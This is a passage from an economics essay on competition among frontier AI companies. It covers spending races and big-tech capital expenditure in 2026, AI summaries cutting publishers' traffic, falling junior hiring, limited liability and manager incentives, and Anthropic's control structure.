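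If the four companies agreed to spend half as much, each one's expected profit would rise to 15.6. But a company that broke the agreement and spent 24.9 would expect a profit of 22.1, while the other three would each expect only 8.3. The waste grows with the number of competitors. Two companies together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90% of it.

The market for AI is a prize that grows with investment, but growth alone doesn't remove the problem. By Corchón's formula, if every dollar of spending adds 50 cents to the prize, the four companies spend 150 and the prize grows to 175. They keep 25 between them, the same as if the prize were fixed. The group gains from the spending only if each dollar adds more than a dollar to the prize.

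Other changes to the contest matter more. Companies spend less if the outcome depends more on luck or skill and less on money. A contest can also help one company and hurt another if they value the prize differently. Suppose one company values the prize at 300 and its only rival values it at 100. The first company's expected profit is about 169 from the contest, compared with 150 from a coin toss, while the rival's falls from 50 to about 6. A strong company may therefore welcome a spending race that lowers the two companies' combined profit.

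People may spend more than the formula predicts. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reviews laboratory research in which players often do, and sometimes spend more in total than the prize is worth.

### Taking customers from rivals

A data center can earn money even if its owner never dominates the market, but companies may still build too much. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) shows this with a model in which each company must pay a set-up cost to enter.

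Suppose each company pays a set-up cost of 1, and the margin on each unit (its price minus the cost of making it) is 8 minus the industry's total output. With three companies, each does best by selling 2 units at a margin of 2, and earns 3 after the set-up cost. If a fourth joins, each sells 1.6 units at a margin of 1.6. Entry is worthwhile for the newcomer, which earns 1.56 after the set-up cost. But only 0.4 of its 1.6 units add to the industry's output. The other 1.2 replace sales by the incumbents, an effect Mankiw and Whinston call business stealing, and the incumbents' combined profit falls by 4.32.

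Companies keep entering until there are seven, at which point none of them makes a profit. In the next table, the customers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they paid.

| Companies | Owners' total profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 7 | 0 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

Owners would do best with one company, society as a whole with three, and customers with seven, where the price is lowest. An agreement to build less could therefore raise profits at the public's expense. For example, going from three companies to one would give owners 6 more but leave customers 10 worse off.

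Mankiw and Whinston compare free entry with what is best for society, which is a stricter test of excess than industry profit. By that test, entry can be too low if products differ, because customers gain from variety that a newcomer can't fully charge for. They also find that the loss to society from free entry tends to disappear as set-up costs become small, but set-up costs in frontier AI are far from small.

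### Investing out of fear

Companies in these two models invest because they expect to gain, or at least break even. The economist James Crotty described companies that invest because they fear what will happen if they don't, which he called "coerced investment" in his 1993 article *Rethinking Marxian Investment Theory*. Ganz uses the phrase "competitively coerced investment".

In a simple example, two companies can each spend 100 on new equipment. If both do, each earns back only 90 and loses 10. If only one does, the other loses 40 of its existing profit. A company that expects its rival to invest will therefore invest too, since losing 10 is better than losing 40, even though both companies would be better off if neither invested.

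If a company's rival holds back, the company's best choice depends on what it would earn by investing alone. If it would gain 20, it invests anyway, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it would lose 5, perhaps because the technology is overhyped, it would rather wait as long as its rival waits. This is an assurance game, in which the fear that a rival will invest can be enough to make a company invest.

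*The Impact of Profitability, Financial Fragility and Competitive Regime Shifts* (Crotty and Goldstein, 1992) had already set out a model of investment under this kind of pressure. In the model, managers normally balance growth against the danger of debts they can't pay. But if new competition pushes the company's profit margin below the level it needs to survive, they will borrow to invest in cutting costs even while profits are falling. Crotty and Goldstein tested the model on American manufacturing from 1954 to 1988 and reported strong support, though data on a whole sector can't show what its managers feared. The model also allows competition to reduce investment overall, because lower profits and heavier debts discourage it.

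In *Structural Contradictions of the Global Neoliberal Regime* (2000), Crotty cites a *Business Week* report that carmakers could build 20 million more vehicles a year than they could sell. They still kept building plants, because leaving the industry would have destroyed most of the value of their factories and organizations, nobody knew which companies would lose, and the survivors could expect high profits. Crotty considered this investment rational for each company but irrational for the economy.

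### What four companies are spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, such as buildings and servers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at roughly $250 billion in 2024. Tom's Hardware reported about $410 billion for 2025. The companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion Fitzgerald counted in January.

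The following table covers the third quarter of 2026. The capex and cash-flow figures come mainly from a *Financial Times* report relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus capex.

| Company | Capex planned for 2026 | Third-quarter capex | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue (growth in a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
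| Amazon | $220bn | $75.8bn | −$33.5bn | $46bn (39%) |
| Alphabet | $195bn–$205bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | $30.7bn (103%) |
| Microsoft | $170bn | $45.2bn | $18.6bn | $33.2bn (48%) |
| Meta | $135bn–$145bn | $35bn | −$2.1bn | none reported |

The Microsoft cloud figure is for Azure, as given in ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Cloud revenue is an imperfect measure of AI revenue because it includes ordinary storage and computing and leaves out any extra advertising revenue that AI brings in.

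Spending will rise again in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars unless the industry slows AI development. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, Bank of America estimates that the big cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash.

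So far, the four companies have been able to pay for nearly all of this with cash from their own businesses. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations brought in $498 billion and they spent $496.7 billion on capex, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left after capex. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025.

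They are also borrowing more. The four and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, LaC News24 reports. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. It still held $265.1 billion in cash and securities, so it borrowed by choice. Debt matters to the owners partly because lenders can end up bearing some of a loss.

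Capex also understates what the companies have promised to spend. Fitzgerald notes that Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that haven't begun. Meta will put up only 20% of the $41 billion cost of its data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, but it has agreed to rent them once they open.

### What the executives say

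Some executives have said they would rather build too much than too little. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that Alphabet could find other uses for spare infrastructure. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in building too little.

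These remarks fit Crotty's theory, but an executive who was simply confident of high returns could also have made them. Amazon's Andy Jassy sounded confident in October 2026, when he called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and told analysts that Amazon could fund its plans. He also said that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the world didn't work that way. A single owner of all four companies might well build more slowly and buy better chips later, so competition can make companies build too early even if the total capacity isn't excessive.

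Alphabet also has an older business to protect. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that its search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 17% in the second and 19% in the first. An Alphabet executive attributed the slowdown in search advertising to greater use of AI Mode, the company's own chatbot for search, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. If people would otherwise take their questions to a rival's chatbot, Alphabet may be right to replace its own product with a less profitable one. The investment would then limit a loss, as the equipment does in the two-company example.

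Investors' reactions don't settle whether Alphabet is building too much capacity. Its shares fell almost 13% after these results, but its profit had also missed forecasts. According to CNA, investors worried both that Alphabet would overspend and that it would spend too little and fall behind.

### The case that the spending is sound

If customers will pay more for the computing power than it costs to provide, even a single owner of all four companies would build on this scale, so the companies' high spending doesn't prove that they are building too much.

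There is good evidence of demand. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year, its operating income more than tripled to $11.1 billion, and it has $561 billion in unfilled orders. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because demand was weak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

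This makes it hard to argue that the companies have too much capacity now, but it is weaker evidence about the capacity they are ordering for later years. Some of their biggest customers are AI developers that depend on investors' money, so part of today's demand could disappear if those investors lost confidence. Efficiency gains could also reduce how much computing power the industry needs. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it does, its existing servers could do the same work with capacity to spare, unless cheaper AI attracts enough new use to fill them.

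### The telecoms boom

American telecoms companies made a similar bet in the late 1990s. They laid fiber-optic cable to carry internet traffic, which WorldCom, one of the largest of them, claimed was doubling every 100 days. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. New equipment also let each fiber carry far more data, and much of the cable went unused.

Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with reported assets of about $22 billion. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, though accounting fraud contributed to its collapse.

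Users did much better, because the price of sending data fell steeply and later internet companies could use cheap cable that the original investors had paid for. The seven companies in Mankiw and Whinston's market also leave most of the benefit to customers, but their owners break even because they judge demand correctly. The telecoms investors overestimated demand and lost money as a result.

An AI bust would probably leave users with less than the telecom bust did. Fiber lasts for decades, while Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally last six years. That equipment made up about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure. But the four big companies have much stronger businesses to fall back on than Global Crossing did, so they are more likely to survive a mistake.

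### Figures that would settle the question

The four companies' $730 billion of capex in 2026 has to bring in about $140 billion a year, after running costs such as electricity and staff, to give investors a return of 10% a year. This rough calculation assumes that the companies divide their spending between servers and buildings as Alphabet does, and that the servers last six years and the buildings 20. If the servers are obsolete after three years, the capex has to bring in about $220 billion a year during those three years.

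By the same method, the $410 billion spent in 2025 needs to bring in about $78 billion a year. The three cloud businesses earned about $39 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate. If about half of that is left after running costs, the 2025 spending looks reasonable. The 2026 spending is nearly twice as large, so justifying it will require much faster revenue growth or higher margins.

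The industry's owners as a group gain only from revenue that is new to the industry. If Google Cloud wins a customer from Amazon, Alphabet can treat the revenue as a return on its investment, but the two companies together have gained nothing. A company also gains nothing when its chatbot takes advertising from its own search engine. To show whether the industry as a whole is earning a return, companies would need to report how much of their AI revenue comes from new spending by customers and how much replaces older sales, their own or a rival's.

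Prices and idle capacity would help too. Rents for computing power can fall just because chips improve, but if they fall while many servers stand idle, the industry has probably built too much. Comparing each company's plans with its orders would also be useful. A company that raises its capex because its own orders have grown is responding to customers. If it raises capex after a rival's announcement, with no change in its orders, it is more likely to be in a contest. All four companies planned more capex in July 2026 than in January, but cloud sales were also growing quickly, so we can't tell their motives from the increases alone.

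## Using up what the whole industry depends on

AI depends on two things that no company has to replace after using them. Models learn from what people publish on the web, and employers need experienced staff to direct AI and check its work. Someone has to keep paying for new writing and for training beginners, but each company would prefer that others pay.

### How an answer can cost a website its readers

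Any number of AI systems can read a web page without leaving less for the others, unlike boats sharing a fishing ground, but they can reduce the reward for writing new pages. If a chatbot answers a question with information from a website, the user may not visit the site, which then loses the advertising or subscription income the visit might have brought. A site written by volunteers may lose a contributor.

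Suppose an article costs a publisher 80 to produce and earns 100 from visitors. Five AI companies each divert visitors worth 6, so the article earns only 70 and the publisher stops producing such articles. If each article is worth 8 to each AI company, the five could together pay the missing 10 and still gain 30 overall. But a company that paid alone would spend 10 on something worth 8 to it. If one company stopped diverting visitors instead, the article would earn 76, which is still less than it costs to produce.

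Early evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to the other sites. Weekly posts had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, but they then fell by another 20,000 in those six months.

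Experienced users cut back on posting about as much as newcomers, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so the missing posts weren't just beginners' questions. The decline may not extend to every kind of site. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites research by Burtch and colleagues that found fewer questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release but no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. On GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, *Coding Alone?* found that people's output has become less closely tied to how much they take part in public exchanges.

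### Clicks lost to AI summaries

Publishers worry most about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with ordinary search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzed browsing data and found that users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one. Google may show summaries mainly for questions that need fewer clicks anyway, so this comparison doesn't show how many clicks the summaries prevent.

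*No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes a two-week experiment with about 1,000 users, in which Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen found that Google's AI summaries cut clicks by about 40% without measurably improving how people rated their searches. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that people who clicked stayed on the sites about as long whether or not they had seen a summary, so the summaries were not merely filtering out visitors who would have left at once.

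The effect on a site's total traffic is smaller, since many searches produce no summary and readers also arrive by other routes. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan compared English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions after Google switched on the summaries in the United States. They now estimate that visits from search engines fell by about 5%, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. An earlier version of the paper, which used total page views, put the decline at about 15%. Google objects that the data combine all search engines, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

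France provides a more recent but rougher comparison. Journal du Net's *AI Overviews* reports that human visits to 5,372 French sites fell by an average of 7.5% in the three months after the summaries arrived in July 2026. Summer holidays could explain part of the drop. But Google's share of the sites' traffic also fell, from 56.7% to 52.9%, while the share from other search engines held steady, which points to a change at Google.

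### Why publishers don't simply leave

Site owners can block crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to copy web pages. The *Wall Street Journal* now blocks bots by default, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. AI companies lose access to a page as soon as its owner blocks their crawlers, so these restrictions could hurt them well before publishers start to close.

Google has been harder to refuse because publishers depend on it for readers. In September 2025, a US judge declined to give publishers a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products, citing a lack of evidence. Google has since introduced an opt-out, and the search consultant Cyrus Shepard tested it by removing his own site from the AI features for four weeks. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* reports that he estimated the features normally supplied about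 21% of the site's Google clicks, and that he opted back in. His site may be unusual, since he had worked to get AI features to cite it.

Publishers therefore have a collective-action problem of their own. If they all left, Google would have much less to summarize and more reason to pay them. But if only one leaves, Google can summarize a competitor's page instead, and the publisher that left loses whatever clicks the AI features were sending it.

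### Paying for new writing, or doing without it

AI companies have begun to pay some publishers. Digiday reports that Apple is paying for material used in its Siri assistant. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes licensing pilots and payment tests at Google. These deals suit large publishers better than small sites, whose work may be worth less than the cost of negotiating.

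Payment per crawl avoids the negotiation by charging a set fee each time a crawler fetches a page. In the example, a fee of 2 from each of the five companies would keep the article in production and leave each company 6 better off. A company that refused to pay couldn't read the article, so none could free ride. But this works only if the site can recognize and block crawlers that don't pay, and a company that pays once to copy a page may then use it in many answers. A fee paid to a site's owner also might not bring back volunteers who used to answer questions for other people.

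Developers can also train models on synthetic data, text that other models generated. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare this to photocopying a photocopy. The comparison is too pessimistic for some computer code, because a developer can run the code and discard what fails. But a model can't accurately report yesterday's council meeting or a fault in new software if nobody has described it.

Conversations with users can also substitute for public writing, and the company that runs the chatbot can keep them private. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could strengthen the leading company, because its rivals would have less public writing to learn from. A company with many users might therefore accept a shrinking public web, even though this harms the industry as a whole.

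So far, publishers have borne most of the loss. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers whose visits from Google search fell by a median of 10% year over year in mid-2025, while Google's advertising revenue kept growing. None of these studies shows that AI models have become worse because people are publishing less.

Google's search chatbot, AI Mode, may also be driving users to competitors. In a week-long experiment with 1,100 people, those whom researchers sent to AI Mode were more likely to use a competing search engine, according to Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*. But this points to dissatisfaction with the product, which would hurt Google even if publishers wrote as much as ever.

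For AI companies, the loss will probably show up first as licensing fees, which some already pay. Shortages would come later, starting with subjects such as news and new software, where old pages quickly go out of date. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on equipment can afford a great deal of writing, so a lasting loss is more likely in subjects that depend on volunteers or on small sites that no licensing deal covers.

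### Why train someone for a rival?

In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker analyzed who would pay for workers' training. Some skills, such as knowing how a company's internal systems work, are useful to only one employer. Others, such as programming, are useful to many. If a firm teaches a beginner to program, competing firms will offer her a wage that matches her new value, so the firm must pay her as much or lose her, and it earns nothing from the training either way. Becker concluded that beginners would pay for this kind of training themselves by accepting low wages while they learned.

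In the late 1990s, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained why firms often pay for general training even though workers can take those skills to other employers. Changing jobs is hard, and other employers can't easily judge what a worker has learned, so training raises her productivity by more than it raises her wage. Her employer keeps the difference, so it has a reason to train her. If she leaves, her next employer can get a similar benefit without paying for the training.

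Suppose that training a beginner costs a firm 70, with 50 going to her wages and 20 to colleagues' time. While training, she does routine work that the firm would otherwise pay 60 for, so the net cost is 10. Once trained, she brings in 20 more than her wage, wherever she works. If she has a 60% chance of staying, the firm expects to get back 12, for a net gain of 2. Firms as a group gain 10, because whichever firm employs her gets the 20.

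AI that does the routine work more cheaply reduces what the firm saves by giving that work to her.

| Cost of getting the routine work done without her | Net cost of training her | Training firm's expected gain | Gain to all firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (before AI) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 52 | 18 | −6 | 2 |
| 45 | 25 | −13 | −5 |

At 52, each firm does better by not training beginners, whatever the others do, although all the firms would gain if they all trained them. At 45, the firms would no longer gain even if they all did so. Stopping then does the firms no harm, but beginners lose a way into the profession.

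A beginner could restore the firm's incentive at 52 by accepting a wage below 44. Many cannot afford to, and *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) points out that they can't easily borrow either, because a lender cannot repossess a skill. They have to work in exchange for their training, and AI has made their work less valuable. In Ide's model, automation raises output at first but can slow later growth because more beginners learn from less capable experts. This can happen even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same.

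AI could also encourage training. Ide finds that growth can speed up if AI lets the best experts supervise more beginners. If AI helped each experienced worker bring in 35 more than her wage, the firm in the example would expect to get back 21, more than the 18 it spends on training.

### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

The most careful study so far is Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026). It followed 5,414 firms that already used GitHub's other software when GitHub began selling Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to businesses in January 2023. Firms that buy AI may differ from those that don't, so Raymond and Dillon used the dates on which each firm was already due to review its GitHub contract. These dates had nothing to do with Copilot, but firms were more likely to adopt it after a review.

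A year after the review, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than firms that had not yet reached theirs. Only some had adopted Copilot because of the review, so the implied effect on those firms is larger, at 29% fewer hires a quarter. That estimate is uncertain, ranging from a 61% fall to a 9% rise.

Companies that adopted GitHub Copilot hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers, with no detectable fall in hiring of experienced ones, and they did not lay off more people. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring does little to promote the product.

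Other studies also found declines in junior employment. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) cites Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that junior employment at adopting firms fell by 9% to 10% within six quarters, mainly because the firms hired fewer people. Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink found that senior employment at adopting firms across 41 countries rose by 6.7% over five years while junior employment fell by 3%, according to People Matters' *AI adoption boosts senior hiring by 6.7% while junior jobs fall 3%*.

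Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge* reports that beginners also make up a smaller share of staff at start-ups built around AI (19%) than at other start-ups (30%). Adjusting for industry and age shrinks the gap to about four percentage points.

Anthropic's hiring has changed in the same direction. People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires, even as it hired more technical staff overall. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Most of those people presumably learned their trade at other employers.

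There is less evidence that firms in general are hiring people trained by other firms instead of training their own. If they were, firms that adopt AI should be hiring a larger number of experienced people from outside. Raymond and Dillon found that outside hiring of experienced software engineers fell by about 13%, though the engineers whom firms did hire for experienced posts had more years of experience.

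### Interest rates and remote work

The decline in junior hiring may have other causes besides AI. Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot went on sale to businesses, as the US central bank was raising interest rates. Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and changes in the tax treatment of software research may have further discouraged hiring. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot accounts for between 10% and 51% of the fall in technical hiring from 2022 to 2024 at the firms they studied. The upper figure assumes that every firm that adopted Copilot responded as strongly as those that adopted it because of a review.

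Remote work could matter too, because beginners may learn less when they rarely sit beside experienced colleagues. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that young Americans' employment had fallen in occupations exposed to AI even when jobs that can be done remotely were left out. Interest rates and remote work also affected firms with early and late reviews alike, so Raymond and Dillon's comparison of these firms makes both less likely to explain the part they attribute to Copilot.

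### When a shortage would reach employers

Governments or industries could pay firms to train beginners. In the example, the training firm's rivals expect to gain 8 from each beginner, a 40% chance of getting 20. A payment of 8 to the training firm, the kind of bounty Pigou proposed, would turn its loss of 6 into a gain of 2. If the AI cost 45, the firm would still choose not to train, and so would the firms if they decided as a group. A contract that made the worker repay 20 if she left would have the same effect on the firm, but her employer could then underpay her, knowing she couldn't afford to leave.

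Any shortage of experienced staff will take years to appear. In Raymond and Dillon's data, experienced software engineers had finished their first degree an average of 8.7 years earlier, and junior engineers 4.8 years earlier. The gap is about four years, so a beginner nobody hired in 2024 might otherwise have filled an experienced post in about 2028. One year after the contract reviews, the firms' total technical headcount had not detectably changed.

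The ability to supervise AI could weaken sooner. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, some worried about losing deeper technical skills or becoming less able to oversee AI's work. A company that caused this loss would suffer it directly, so it has its own reason to prevent it.

If a shortage comes, employers will have to pay experienced people more. Rich AI companies will be able to outbid smaller firms, so the employers that suffer most may not be the ones that cut the most training. The shortage may never come, because newer AI systems that carry out long programming tasks on their own could replace experienced engineers too. In that case, the firms that stopped training beginners would have lost little, but the beginners they didn't hire would still have missed the chance to start a career.

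## When managers, owners and the public bear different shares of the loss

Even without rivals, a company may take a risk that does more harm than good because other people would bear most of the loss.

### Damages a company cannot pay

Courts can order a company to pay for the harm it causes, but it can't pay more than it has. Limited liability protects the shareholders' other wealth, so the victims can't collect the rest from them. Lawyers call a company that can't pay in full "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a company will treat any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets.

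Suppose a company has assets of 10, and its product has a 1% chance of causing harm worth 5,000. A precaution that costs 1 would remove the danger, saving society an expected 50. But the company can lose at most 10, so avoiding a 1% chance of that loss is worth only 0.1 to it. It skips the precaution because doing so leaves it 0.9 better off on average.

If the harm were ten times as great, the company would make the same choice. The precaution is worth its price only to a company with assets of more than 100. Even a company with assets of 1,000 would refuse a precaution that cost 20, because the precaution would save it only 10.

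Skipping the precaution leaves the owners in this example better off at the public's expense, so they are not acting against their own interests. They have reason to oppose a rule that would make them pay for the full harm, even if it also applied to every competitor.

Shavell points out that such a company may also enter a business it should stay out of. One of his examples is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. If the company in the example above had no precaution available, it would sell its product for any expected profit above 0.1, even though the expected harm is 50.

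Whether a precaution is worthwhile for a company also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose the precaution halves the risk instead of removing it. A company then needs assets of more than 200 for the precaution to be worthwhile under strict liability, but just over 100 under a negligence rule, because a company that takes the precaution owes nothing if an accident still happens.

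The company also has little reason to buy insurance. Full coverage at a fair price would cost 50, five times its assets, and almost all of the premium would cover harm that the company would not otherwise pay for. Shavell's later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), studied rules that require companies to insure or to hold enough assets.

This problem is worst among small AI developers. Alphabet could pay for most accidents in full from its cash and securities. But an AI-assisted pandemic could cost more than any company is worth. Even a rich company pays only if victims can prove in court that it was responsible.

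Debt gives owners another way to pass on losses. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and owes 80, leaving the owners 20. It can take a gamble that is equally likely to leave it with 130 or 50. On average, the gamble loses 10. But the owners get either 50 or nothing, for an average of 25, so they gain 5 while the lenders lose 15. Lenders who expect this will charge more interest or forbid the gamble.

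### Managers who leave before the loss

Managers can also take risks that hurt their own shareholders. Suppose skipping a safety test adds 10 to a company's profit in each of the next three years but loses it 60 in the fifth. A manager who receives 1% of each year's profit and retires after the third year collects an extra 0.3, while the owners end up 30 worse off. If she also had to keep 2% of the shares until the sixth year, she would lose 0.6 on them and would be better off running the test.

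Fear of losing a job can affect managers in much the same way as a bonus. A chief executive who delays a product and loses customers has to defend the delay to the board. If he releases it when competitors release theirs and it fails, he can say that the whole industry made the same mistake.

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed financial executives at 401 companies and interviewed 20 executives. At the listed companies, 80% of respondents said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value.

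One question described a project with a 16% return at a company whose capital cost 12%. If the company would still meet the analysts' earnings forecast, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If the project would push earnings 10 cents a share below the forecast, they put it at 59%. Executives at technology companies put it at 51% in that case, though the difference from other companies was barely statistically significant.

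Executives cared more about their reputations than about bonuses. About 77% agreed that meeting earnings targets helps the management team's reputation, while 40% agreed that it helps employees earn bonuses. One executive said they would be out of a job if they missed the target.

Only about a tenth of the people Graham and colleagues approached took part, and the questions were hypothetical. Many executives also thought they were acting in the shareholders' interest, because the market reacts so badly to a missed forecast.

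The survey didn't cover safety testing, but a manager who needs to save money this quarter could cut it as easily as maintenance. Earnings pressure is a weaker explanation for the boom in data centers, since it should make managers more reluctant to spend. But companies deduct the cost of a data center from reported profits over the years the equipment lasts, which reduces that pressure.

### Bank chiefs who lost money with their shareholders

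If short-term pay had caused the banking crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks whose chief executives held large stakes in them should have done better than the rest. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this on 95 American banks by comparing each chief executive's pay and holdings at the end of 2006 with the bank's results during the crisis.

The median bank chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay. Banks whose chiefs had holdings worth one standard deviation more had share returns about 10 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for bank size and other characteristics, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no clear link between large cash bonuses and poor returns.

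The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of them reported no sales of their shares during the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that the executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders and were surprised by the result.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) found in *The Wages of Failure* that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers came out ahead, even though the banks' collapse wiped out the shares they still held. Between 2000 and 2008, the Bear Stearns executives took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman executives about $1 billion. Both amounts were much more than the executives' shares had been worth at the start of the period.

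The two findings are compatible, because an executive can lose a fortune in two years and still be richer than he was eight years earlier. Neither shows what the same executives would have earned by being cautious, so we can't tell from them whether taking the risks left the executives better off.

The banks are a reason for AI companies not to rely on share ownership to make managers careful. A manager with a large stake shares the owners' gains and losses. In the judgment-proof example, the owners gain by skipping the precaution, so paying the manager in shares would give her more reason to skip it. Share ownership also doesn't help when managers and owners both underestimate a danger.

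### Investors who own the whole market

Widely diversified investors, often called "universal owners", can bear more of a harm than the company that causes it. Condon gives BlackRock as an example.

Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 in harm would fall on other listed companies. The precaution then saves shareholders as a whole about 20 and costs them 1, for a net gain of about 19. A fund that owns 5% of every company gains about 0.95, while an investor who owns only the company at fault loses money. Universal owners like this fund have a similar reason to dislike races, because the two firms competing for the prize of 100 are together worth 95 if both are careful and 75 if both hurry.

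A universal owner's interests still differ from the public's, because the other 3,000 of harm falls on people and organizations outside the stock market. If the precaution cost 25, it would still be worthwhile for society, but the fund would oppose it because it would save shareholders only about 20.

Funds also seem unlikely to act. The fund in the example should spend no more than 0.95 on persuading the company under Olson's condition for acting alone, even though shareholders as a whole would gain 20 times as much. The firm that manages the fund has even less reason to spend money. If it charges clients 0.1% of their assets each year, a gain of 0.95 raises its yearly income by less than 0.001. These problems add to the ones Tallarita raised about climate change, such as conflicts between clients in different funds.

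Shareholder proposals in the United States are usually advisory, so companies can ignore them, and a founder with most of the votes can defeat them anyway. Meta resisted shareholder activists for years when they tried to raise children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* in The Straits Times. The activists were warning about a cost that Meta's own shareholders eventually bore. Investors who asked Meta to give up profit for the sake of other companies would have a weaker argument.

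### Who controls the frontier companies

Anthropic has tried to protect its leaders from shareholders who want faster profits. In late 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus describes how power is divided among three main groups.

| Group | Power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Public investors | 49.9% of votes on general matters, shared with other holders of ordinary shares | Rises and falls with the share price |
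| The seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | Large personal shareholdings, most of which they have pledged to charity |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |

The founders' votes come from a single special share. Because these votes don't depend on their economic stake, the founders would keep their majority even if they sold or gave away all their ordinary shares, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* explains.

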